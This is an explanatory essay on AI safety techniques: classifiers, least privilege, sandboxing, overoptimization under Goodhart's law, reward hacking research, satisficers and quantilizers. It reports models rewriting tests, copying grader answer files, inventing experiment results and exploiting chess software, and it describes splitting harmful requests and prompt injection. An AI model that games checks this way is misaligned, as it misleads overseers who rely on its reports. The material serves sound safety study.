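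### Splitting a task into harmless parts

A classifier that classifies every request correctly can still miss harm that comes from combining requests. Suppose a bank's assistant may tell junior staff the balance of any single account, but not a customer's total savings. An employee can ask for the balance of each of the customer's accounts and add them up to get the total, even though every request was allowed.

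People can split dangerous research or a cyberattack in a similar way. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. One response is to check requests together instead of one at a time. By default, Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests, though it exempts some cybersecurity customers. This may help when all the requests go to one company, but nobody has the full record if someone splits them among several companies' models or runs some of them on a downloaded model.

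Filtering has an advantage here, because a model that never learned a fact can't supply it, however innocent the question looks. But if all the parts of a harmful task are ordinary knowledge, a developer would have to remove a large amount of useful science to be sure that nobody could assemble the parts.

### Limiting actions instead of knowledge

Limits on action scope avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on removing knowledge from the model. If the bank's mortgage assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't move money, even if its training covered banking and hacking in depth. Nobody has to find the part of the network responsible for theft or decide which questions about payments are suspicious.

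Bengio and colleagues put *least privilege* first among ten principles for managing AI agents. It means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. For example, an agent that summarizes customers' emails needs to read them but not to send or delete any. They also recommend *sandboxing*, which confines an agent to a controlled environment to limit the effects of its mistakes. A programming agent, for instance, might work on a copy of a company's software with no connection to the version customers use.

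Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so they can hold even when the model misbehaves. One common attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document that it will read. The email agent might try to follow hidden instructions to forward every message to a stranger, but it would fail without permission to send email. A classifier, by contrast, would have to recognize the attack to stop it.

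Permissions still need some thought, because ones that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read confidential files and send email can leak the files, but it couldn't if it saw only public documents or had no way to send anything out.

A sandbox is software, and software has flaws. Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting them, so a sandbox that contains a weaker model may not contain one of these. Limits on actions therefore still depend partly on what the model knows, though less than filters and classifiers do. Physical separation, such as running the model on a machine with no network connection, leaves fewer flaws to exploit but rules out many jobs people want agents to do.

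Limits on actions do little when the harm comes from the answer itself. Someone who wants help with a dangerous virus needs only text from the model and would do any laboratory work themselves. Developers have to rely on filtering, unlearning or classifiers against that kind of misuse. Action limits are more useful against accidents and agents that pursue the wrong goal, since both usually require the system to act.

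Permissions are also the easiest of these restrictions to change, and a customer has a good reason to widen them if that lets the agent get more work done. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for agents is spread among the developers of models, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. A developer can recommend narrow permissions but often can't control which ones a customer chooses.

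## Why might hard optimization be the real source of danger?

Filters, classifiers and permissions all make a system narrower, but some researchers think the more important danger is optimizing too hard for an imperfect score. A general model that answers legal questions, writes code and plans holidays may do little harm without that pressure. In their view, serious trouble starts when training or search finds the rare outputs that score extremely well for the wrong reasons. If they are right, limiting optimization could make even a very broad system fairly safe. Narrow systems could still exploit their scores if only their breadth were limited, like the boat that circled a lagoon for points.

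### How selection favors errors

The argument starts from a simple equation, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use to describe any proxy objective:

score = true goal + error

An output can score highly because it is good or because its score is too high, so keeping only the highest-scoring outputs selects for scoring errors as well as quality.

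Suppose a model drafts many answers to a question and a second model scores them. The answers' true quality averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The scorer's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the errors don't depend on quality. The last column of the table adds a flaw in which one answer in 1,000 contains invented references. These lower the answer's true quality to 20 but make the scorer overrate it by 100 points.

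| Answers kept | Average score, without the flaw | Average quality, without the flaw | Average quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best-scoring 10% | 75 | 62 | 62 |
| Best-scoring 1% | 88 | 69 | 64 |
| Best-scoring 0.1% | 98 | 74 | 20 |

Without the flaw, half of every point gained is error, so the score overstates quality more as selection gets stricter, but stricter selection still gives better answers. With the flaw, selection works just as well at first, because only one in a hundred of the best-scoring 10% of answers has invented references. But answers with invented references make up a tenth of the best-scoring 1% and all of the best-scoring 0.1%, which takes about 10 bits of selection to reach. If the true quality of these answers had been average, the strictest selection would have given a quality of 50, no better than picking at random.

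### Why the rarest errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the result depends on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Adult height has a thin tail because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail because some people are many thousands of times as rich as average. Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that errors are independent of the true goal.

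| Errors | True goal | As selection gets stricter, the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (thin tail) | Normal | keeps improving |
| Exponential (heavier tail) | Has a maximum | improves, then levels off |
| Power law (heavy tail) | Has a maximum | improves, then falls back to its original average |

Suppose two candidates differ by one point in true quality. The better one can reach a given score with an error one point smaller. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that this point matters more as the required score rises. With exponential errors, the point improves the better candidate's odds by the same factor however high the required score is. With power-law errors, an error of 1,000 is almost as likely as one of 999, so at high scores the better candidate loses nearly all its advantage and the selected group ends up about average in true quality.

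In the power-law case, very strict selection leaves the goal where it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this case as harmful because stricter selection eventually makes the goal worse than moderate selection would. The goal can end up worse than with no selection only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if errors have the heaviest tails among the worst options, strict selection can make the goal fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and vary equally at every level of the goal.

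If the goal also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. In one such case, where the errors had the heavier tail, the harmful effect appeared only after about 22 bits of selection, equivalent to picking the best of roughly four million candidates.

A high correlation between score and goal can give little protection against hard optimization. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%. If errors are normal, their formula implies that a score with a 0.99 correlation stays informative until one keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion. A developer who compared the score with human judgments on ordinary outputs might not be able to tell whether the errors were heavy-tailed or normal.

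One simulation modeled a recommender system whose score underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting with the highest score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting achieved 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the errors, optimization keeps improving the goal however the two are related. They also built a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so strict selection drives the goal toward its minimum. In that example, a lighter tail made the goal fall faster. The damage therefore depends both on how heavy the tail is and on whether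 the outputs the score overrates are bad ones.

### The case for a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has a limited size, learns from limited data and stops short of the best possible solution.
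2. The objective is only a proxy anyway, because nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose system.
3. The model's behavior therefore differs from what its developers intended, and the difference can grow in any respect that the objective leaves out.
4. This difference is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal, so strong optimization will plausibly make the results worse at some point.
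5. Nobody can locate that point in advance, because doing so would take a mathematical description of the true goal.
6. Strong optimization also favors instrumental goals in systems that act on their own, such as avoiding shutdown, so going too far could mean losing control of them permanently.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit a model's capacity so that it can't be optimized beyond a certain point.

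In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on tails. They study very capable systems that maximize a fixed objective about outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, making such an objective safe takes an impractical amount of information, because its designer has to rule out every disastrous way of achieving it.

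One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

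### Where the case is weakest

The first two steps of Maier and colleagues' argument are hard to dispute, but the step to heavy tails is much less secure. They acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and no one can show that the errors have a heavier tail than the true goal without being able to describe that goal. Their reason for expecting a heavier tail is that a general-purpose objective leaves out a great many things. But many small, independent errors tend to add up to a normal distribution, which has a thin tail. A heavy tail requires a few enormous errors or many that occur together. That may well happen when a capable model finds a way to tamper with its own tests, but it doesn't follow just from the objective being incomplete.

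Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people who know that a blackout is bad in one city don't have to learn it again for the next. The researchers partly address this by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed would still be huge. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

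It is also hard to decide where to put the limit. If developers can't locate the point where optimization becomes harmful, they can't calculate how large the safety margin should be. Half of today's optimization might still be too much for a new model, or it might give up a lot of harmless improvement. Marklund and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that some combination of proxy and optimization level does better than acting without any information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't give developers a way to choose the level.

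Losing control of an AI system also takes more than a flawed score. A model that flatters people because flattery scores well has been optimized past the useful point, but it isn't resisting anyone. To resist, it would also need to plan ahead and have some way to interfere with its overseers, which depends partly on its action scope. Maier and colleagues accept that this part of their argument assumes instrumental goals will emerge.

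### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models in their 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they had a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters compare 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They used most of these comparisons to train proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized GPT-3 models against those scorers.

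They expressed the amount of optimization as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, they calculated that divergence from N with the standard formula. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score, R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting model's level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

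Larger proxy scorers had a smaller β, so developers could optimize further against them before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the optimized model larger had little effect on when the gold score peaked. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable models exploit a score sooner, because the researchers tried only two sizes and didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate the scorer.

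If the scorers' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score should have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because of answers unlike those in the scorers' training data. For example, a scorer might learn that longer answers tend to be better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences without a separate scorer.

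Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in the gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the data allows only about half a bit to one bit more of useful selection. A developer could use this relationship to limit optimization in advance, but checking it requires a trusted gold score, which nobody has for most of what people want from AI.

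### More reinforcement learning

Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as programming. A model trained this way may learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that this hacking habit spread from a training exercise to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. The model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked 4% of the time initially and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B hacked 3% of the time after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in some settings the gains in score came disproportionately from answers that an independent check rejected, as one would expect if optimization was selecting for errors.

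In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models office-style computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one case, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grading software and copied them in two steps, when an honest solution took about eight. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same base model using reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. But all of the two models' training after the base model differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts, although developers usually train models like it with reinforcement learning too.

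The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They carried out 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start didn't always reach this point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

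Deng and colleagues then built a simulator from 10 runs of a small model and used it to predict the typical timing for a larger one, with an error of about 11%. It also helped them find an order of problems that allowed nearly twice as much training before hacking took over. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes locate the turning point in advance, contrary to what Maier and colleagues claim. However, the study covered only two loopholes, and the larger model had just 4 billion parameters. The method also needs software that can detect the hacking, so it can't warn of a kind nobody has recognized yet.

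Other training runs show that early good behavior can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to hack and failed, went back to solving problems honestly for a while, and later hacked successfully. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that reasoned before answering for more than 20,000 training steps. Its outputs then shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, yet it still earned about the same reward. A developer who stopped watching either run halfway through could have concluded that it was safe to continue.

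### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer does more search while running, so it might also find more ways to exploit a score. The evidence for this is more limited. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in models that fine-tuning had made slightly misaligned. Reasoning increased the internal activity associated with reward hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but in Qwen models the increase was smaller or the activity fell. These measurements of internal activity may not match what the models did.

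Models sometimes use their reasoning to justify a shortcut. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the results of a machine-learning experiment and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Maier and colleagues cite another experiment, in which researchers told models to win against a chess program. Reasoning models such as o3 often exploited flaws in the game's software once they had worked out that the opponent was too strong. Reasoning probably helped the models find these exploits, but their tendency to use them may have come from training. Longer reasoning can also help a model find an honest solution, so its overall effect probably depends on whether an exploit or an honest solution is easier to find.

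### When more optimization does no harm

Some results suggest that developers can keep optimizing if they fix the scoring or the task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With ordinary scoring, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew. When the researchers lowered the scores of unusual-looking answers, accuracy kept rising as they added candidates.

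The kind of change that training makes to a model can matter as well as the amount. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) let training change a model's parameters only in directions taken from a clean training run, which substantially delayed reward hacking. Thaman reduced shortcuts by 88% without making models less successful by making the tasks harder to cheat on. But some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took more of them on harder versions, so good results on easy tasks may not carry over.

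Developers can also replace the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues calculated that training in several rounds, each with a new scorer based on fresh feedback, should give a higher gold score for the same total distance from the starting model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system should keep learning what people want while it works. Both approaches depend on people noticing what is wrong with the system's behavior, which gets harder as its work becomes more difficult to check.

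### What a limit on optimization leaves untouched

Limiting optimization does little to prevent misuse. Someone who asks a model how to make a virus more dangerous wants an accurate answer, and the model may have learned enough during pretraining to give one. This harm can occur even when the score matches what the user wants. A limit could even make misuse easier, because developers use further training to teach models to refuse such requests, and a model with less of that training might refuse less reliably.

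A broad system can also do harm when nobody has optimized it for the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of leading models in simple simulated worlds. Without any training on the tasks, the models got high visible scores but did worse on hidden safety goals. Their earlier general training may have taught them to chase scores, but a limit on further training for these tasks would have come too late to prevent that. When the researchers trained models on the visible score, performance on the hidden goals did not improve and sometimes got worse.

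Other harm comes from ordinary mistakes. An agent with permission to change a hospital's records might misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong ones. This could happen without the agent searching for an unusual plan or exploiting a flaw in its score, and more training might make the mistake less likely. Read-only access would prevent the deletion.

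## How do satisficing and quantilization work, and where do they fail?

*Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, gives the example of asking a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A system that limits its own optimization should paint the car and stop, rather than fill galaxies with pink cars or keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

Mildness would also reduce the risk from flaws in the side-effect penalties that Drexler recommends. A system that optimizes hard will try to push its side effects as close to zero as it can, and in doing so it may well find a subtle flaw in the penalty. A mild system would stop once its side effects were fairly low.

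### Why a goal with a maximum isn't enough

Setting a goal that the system can fully meet isn't enough to get this behavior if the system maximizes its expected score. If the score is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, extra pink cars earn nothing, but the system still ranks a plan with a 99.99% chance of success above one with a 99.9% chance. It might therefore guard the car, or paint a few million more in case something is wrong with the first. If more energy always slightly raises the chance of success, the highest-scoring plan uses all the energy the system can get.

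A satisficer accepts any plan above a threshold, like the broom that needed only a 95% chance of a full cauldron. It can stop once a plan meets the threshold, but extreme plans can meet it too. If the goal is to make one pink car, a plan that fills galaxies with pink cars also has a better than 95% chance of success, so the satisficer would accept it.

How developers define the threshold also matters. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, so a 90% chance of ten is good enough. One reader pointed out that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would also be good enough, since the expected total is ten. Developers could rule out that gamble by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome. But a system that maximizes the expected capped count would again try to make reaching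 nine as certain as possible, and one that only needs an expected capped count above, say, 8.5 may still choose an extreme plan.

Choosing at random among the acceptable plans isn't neutral either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man, where the player can be caught by a ghost, or escape and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, and the system picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible orders, being caught is worth 0, so the system always escapes. In the other four, being caught is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the system escapes half the time, and no order makes being caught more likely than escaping.

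Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of this. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then for satisficers, as for maximizers, at least n times as many goals favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Staying switched on and holding resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, so Turner and Tadepalli interpret the result as a tendency to seek power. But the theorem counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, and developers don't choose goals at random, so it doesn't show how likely a particular trained system is to seek power.

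### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Armstrong's main worry is that a satisficer could become a maximizer, which is more dangerous. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected score, so putting one in charge can't lower the expected score, unless others punish the system for being a maximizer. If a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, rewriting itself as a maximizer should therefore meet the threshold too. When the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way to meet the threshold. A satisficer that can't change its own code could build a separate maximizer instead.

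As several readers pointed out, a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it also has no reason to avoid changing. Armstrong's title is therefore a little overstated, since in most cases a satisficer would be indifferent to becoming a maximizer. Indifference is still a safety problem because a capable system makes many choices while it plans, and at each one, taking the highest-ranked option may be just as easy as taking a random acceptable one.

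In some situations, only a maximizer can meet the threshold. A reader called BruceyB imagined a satisficer, Sally, who needs an expected total of at least nine paperclips and enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes through to a second round, where the host offers her nine and then, if she refuses, ten. If she stays a satisficer, she will have to accept the nine, so her expected total at the start is only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, which would hold out for ten and raise the expected total to exactly nine. Another reader noted that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine. It wouldn't have to rewrite itself, but only because it would already be acting like a maximizer.

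### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q, for example the best tenth when q = 10%. At q = 100% it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to actions a human might take.

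The safety argument takes only a few lines. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution. Discarding everything outside the best fraction leaves actions with a total probability of q. The quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1 again. An action in the best fraction then has probability γ(a)/q, an action outside it has probability 0, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) obeys

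Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost, never negative, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by that cost and adding up over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × base distribution's expected cost

If a human would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% takes it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody has described the disaster in advance, which is the main attraction of quantilization.

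Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score for the same protection. The protection is that expected cost stays within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs are. A rule that gave an action a probability above γ(a)/q would break this limit if that action were the only costly one, so every rule that offers the protection must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under these caps because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the caps allow.

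The theorem assumes that hidden costs can only make an action worse than its score suggests, that the base distribution has a low expected cost, and that the quantilizer makes a single choice. It also treats the hidden costs as completely unknown, so someone who knows which actions are dangerous might do better with another rule.

Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) examines what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose some ordinary human actions do enormous hidden harm, and others do enormous hidden good that balances it on average. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones, so only exact imitation has a guarantee. If the harm has a known limit but the good doesn't, either imitation or ordinary optimization gives the best guarantee, and an intermediate q gives a worse one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015),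 which announced Taylor's work, also says that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

### What stricter selection costs

Choosing q involves a trade-off between score and risk. The table shows this trade-off for normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations above the human average. The last column is the score minus the largest hidden harm the bound allows, assuming for illustration that human actions have an average hidden harm of 0.01 on the same scale.

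| q | Average score | Largest increase in expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1× | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 10× | 1.65 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100× | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000× | −6.63 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the one before, while the risk bound grows tenfold every time. In this example the best q is about 2.6%, which guarantees 1.94. If the hidden harm from human actions were ten times smaller, the best q would be about 0.33%. A developer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how much harm ordinary behavior does, including harm that the score leaves out. That is easier than listing every possible disaster, but still hard when the worst outcomes are so rare that nobody has seen one.

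### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single decision and loosens when an agent makes several. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 12.5%, each action becomes at most 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular pair of actions can become up to 64 times as likely. After n decisions the factor is (1/q)ⁿ, which reaches ten billion for ten decisions at q = 10%.

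This matters less if the harm comes from single actions. The harm then adds up from one decision to the next, and the total stays within 1/q times the human total. Over many decisions, that can still be too much. If a human takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, 10,000 human decisions carry about a 1% risk of disaster. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, the bound allows an average of one disaster over the same number of decisions.

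Harmless actions can also combine to cause harm. Suppose a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the record as software. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the whole sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that limiting each action doesn't limit their combined effect.

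Quantilizing the whole plan at once instead brings the factor back to 1/q but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores are normally distributed and independent. Quantilizing each step with q = 10% raises the total score by about 175 times the standard deviation of one step. Picking from the best 10% of complete plans raises it by only about 17.5 times that standard deviation. Quantilizing a long task therefore gives either weak optimization or a weak guarantee.

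### When the base distribution is unsafe or too ordinary

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. In practice, that distribution would come from a model trained to imitate people, and such models make mistakes. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action that no human would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could take that action every time. Treating all actions as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. For most goals, these quantilizers favor larger sets of options, as satisficers do.

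A good base distribution gives some protection against a quantilizer building a maximizer. MIRI argues that if people hardly ever hand their decisions to a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so, even when delegation would score very well. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is today, because programmers now routinely hand work to AI agents, and a system that imitates them would learn to do the same.

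The same caution makes quantilizers unsuitable for very ambitious goals. If ordinary behavior reaches a goal with probability p, a quantilizer reaches it with probability at most p/q. Suppose a human researcher's next plan has a one in a billion chance of curing a disease. With q = 0.1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in a million. Even odds would require a q of about two in a billion, and a hidden danger could then be up to 500 million times as likely as under ordinary behavior.

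Quantilizers therefore suit jobs where doing somewhat better than a skilled person is enough. Taylor also suggested "targeted-impact" quantilization, which only requires the system to have low impact within a specified domain, so that it can achieve more elsewhere. Developers could break an ambitious goal into small steps that people take fairly often, but this brings back the problem of many decisions.

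### The murderous shortcut

Long tasks can make unsafe plans much more likely than safe ones, even if every unsafe action is extremely rare. A toy model called the murderous shortcut game shows how. An AI agent has to place N bricks in a row to build a toy tower while a human operator is present. At each step it does one of the following, at random:

- places a sound brick, with probability 1/4
- places a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4
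- kills the operator and places a brick, with probability p = 10⁻²⁰
- does nothing, the rest of the time

Training then makes the agent always succeed, so the model includes only sequences that end in a finished tower. If wobbly bricks are acceptable, killing the operator has no particular advantage and doesn't become likely until the tower has around 10²⁰ bricks.

The result changes if the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick. With the operator alive, only sound bricks work, so a quarter of the agent's actions keep the tower on track. With the operator dead, wobbly bricks work too, and that share doubles to a half. Each remaining step therefore doubles the number of successful sequences that involve a killing, compared with those that don't. The odds of a killing among successful sequences are roughly

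4p × 2ᴺ

These odds pass 1 to 1 at 65 bricks. At 75 bricks, the operator dies in 99.9% of successful sequences. Keeping the operator safe through a 1,000-brick tower would require p to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no training method could plausibly achieve.

Taylor's bound still holds in the game, but it no longer limits anything if the quantilizer is required to finish the tower. A random sequence of 75 actions produces a finished tower only about once in 10⁴² attempts, so requiring success amounts to setting q to about 10⁻⁴². A quantilizer with q = 1% would stay safe but would almost always fail to build the tower.

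A better base distribution helps a lot. If the agent imitated a skilled builder who places a sound brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one 1% of the time, killing the operator would gain it very little at each step. By the same arithmetic, the killing would become more likely than not at about 4,100 bricks instead of 65. But anything that widens an agent's options for the rest of a task, such as copying itself onto a thousand servers, could have the same effect as killing the operator. Shorter tasks would also reduce the danger, which is one reason to combine a limit on optimization with a limit on action scope.

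### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Another criticism is that quantilization only restates an old idea, because a quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. For q = 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

In one half of the argument, a fixed random-number program generates a long numbered list of strategies. About one in 1,024 of them is in the best 1/1,024, so the first such strategy probably appears within the first few thousand. An optimizer can specify it by its number, which takes 10 bits plus a few more. Conversely, if strategies are written as strings of bits and short strings are common, the best 10-bit strategy makes up at least some small constant times 1/1,024 of all strategies, so a slightly stricter quantilizer will do at least as well. AI safety researchers had already considered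 restricting what AI systems can output to make them safe, and MIRI's researchers were generally not satisfied with that approach. If the two approaches are equivalent, quantilizers should be no more satisfactory.

However, the equivalence is only about scores, and two systems with similar scores can carry very different risks. An optimizer with a 10-bit output always chooses the highest-scoring option it can express, even if that option scores well because of a terrible error. A quantilizer spreads its choice over many options and can't make any of them more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The argument also depends on a base distribution in which short strings are common, including short commands that start powerful programs. Under a distribution of human actions, such a command could be far rarer than one in 1,024. The criticism is still a useful warning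 that ten bits can do a lot of damage if one of the available actions is to run a dangerous program.

### Has anyone built one?

Nobody appears to have trained a quantilizer at the scale of a modern language model. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The most direct test is Carey's, which used three small games in which a proxy score differed from the real aim:

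| Game | Proxy score | Real aim | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People recorded between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each game. Carey ranked them by proxy score and trained small neural networks to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 50% down to 1%. The quantilizers did better on the real aim than the optimizers in all three games. But imitating all the demonstrations also beat the optimizers, and did somewhat better than quantilization in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Only the quantilizer with q = 1% in Hopper clearly improved on imitation.

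In theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, but it did not. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of the pinball demonstrations amounted to only about four games, compared with about 38 in Hopper. The networks also only approximated the distribution they were supposed to copy.

Best-of-N sampling, which developers already use, is similar to quantilization. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%, with a slightly lower average score (2.51 standard deviations instead of 2.67, if scores are normal). But the samples come from a language model that nobody has shown to be safe, and they are usually single answers, not complete plans. Sampling also takes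 a lot of compute when q is small, since a q of one in a million requires scoring at least a million candidates for each decision. Training a model to act like a quantilizer directly would avoid this, but when a reader suggested it to Forethought, a research organization, one of its researchers replied that how to do so is an open problem.

### Why a divergence penalty is weaker

The usual way to restrain reinforcement learning in language models looks a bit like quantilization. Developers reward the model for

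expected score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods keep a system close to a base distribution, but a quantilizer limits how much more likely each separate action can become, while KL divergence is an average over everything the model does. A model can therefore make a very rare answer vastly more likely at little cost, as long as the answer stays fairly rare.

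Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a billion times, and the scorer overrates it by a million points. If training raises its frequency to one in 100,000, the average score goes up by 10 points, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0001 bits. Suppose the scorer also overrates a one-in-a-trillion answer by 100 million points. Raising its frequency to one in ten million adds another 10 points to the average score and less than 0.000002 bits to the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1% couldn't have made either answer more than 100 times as likely.

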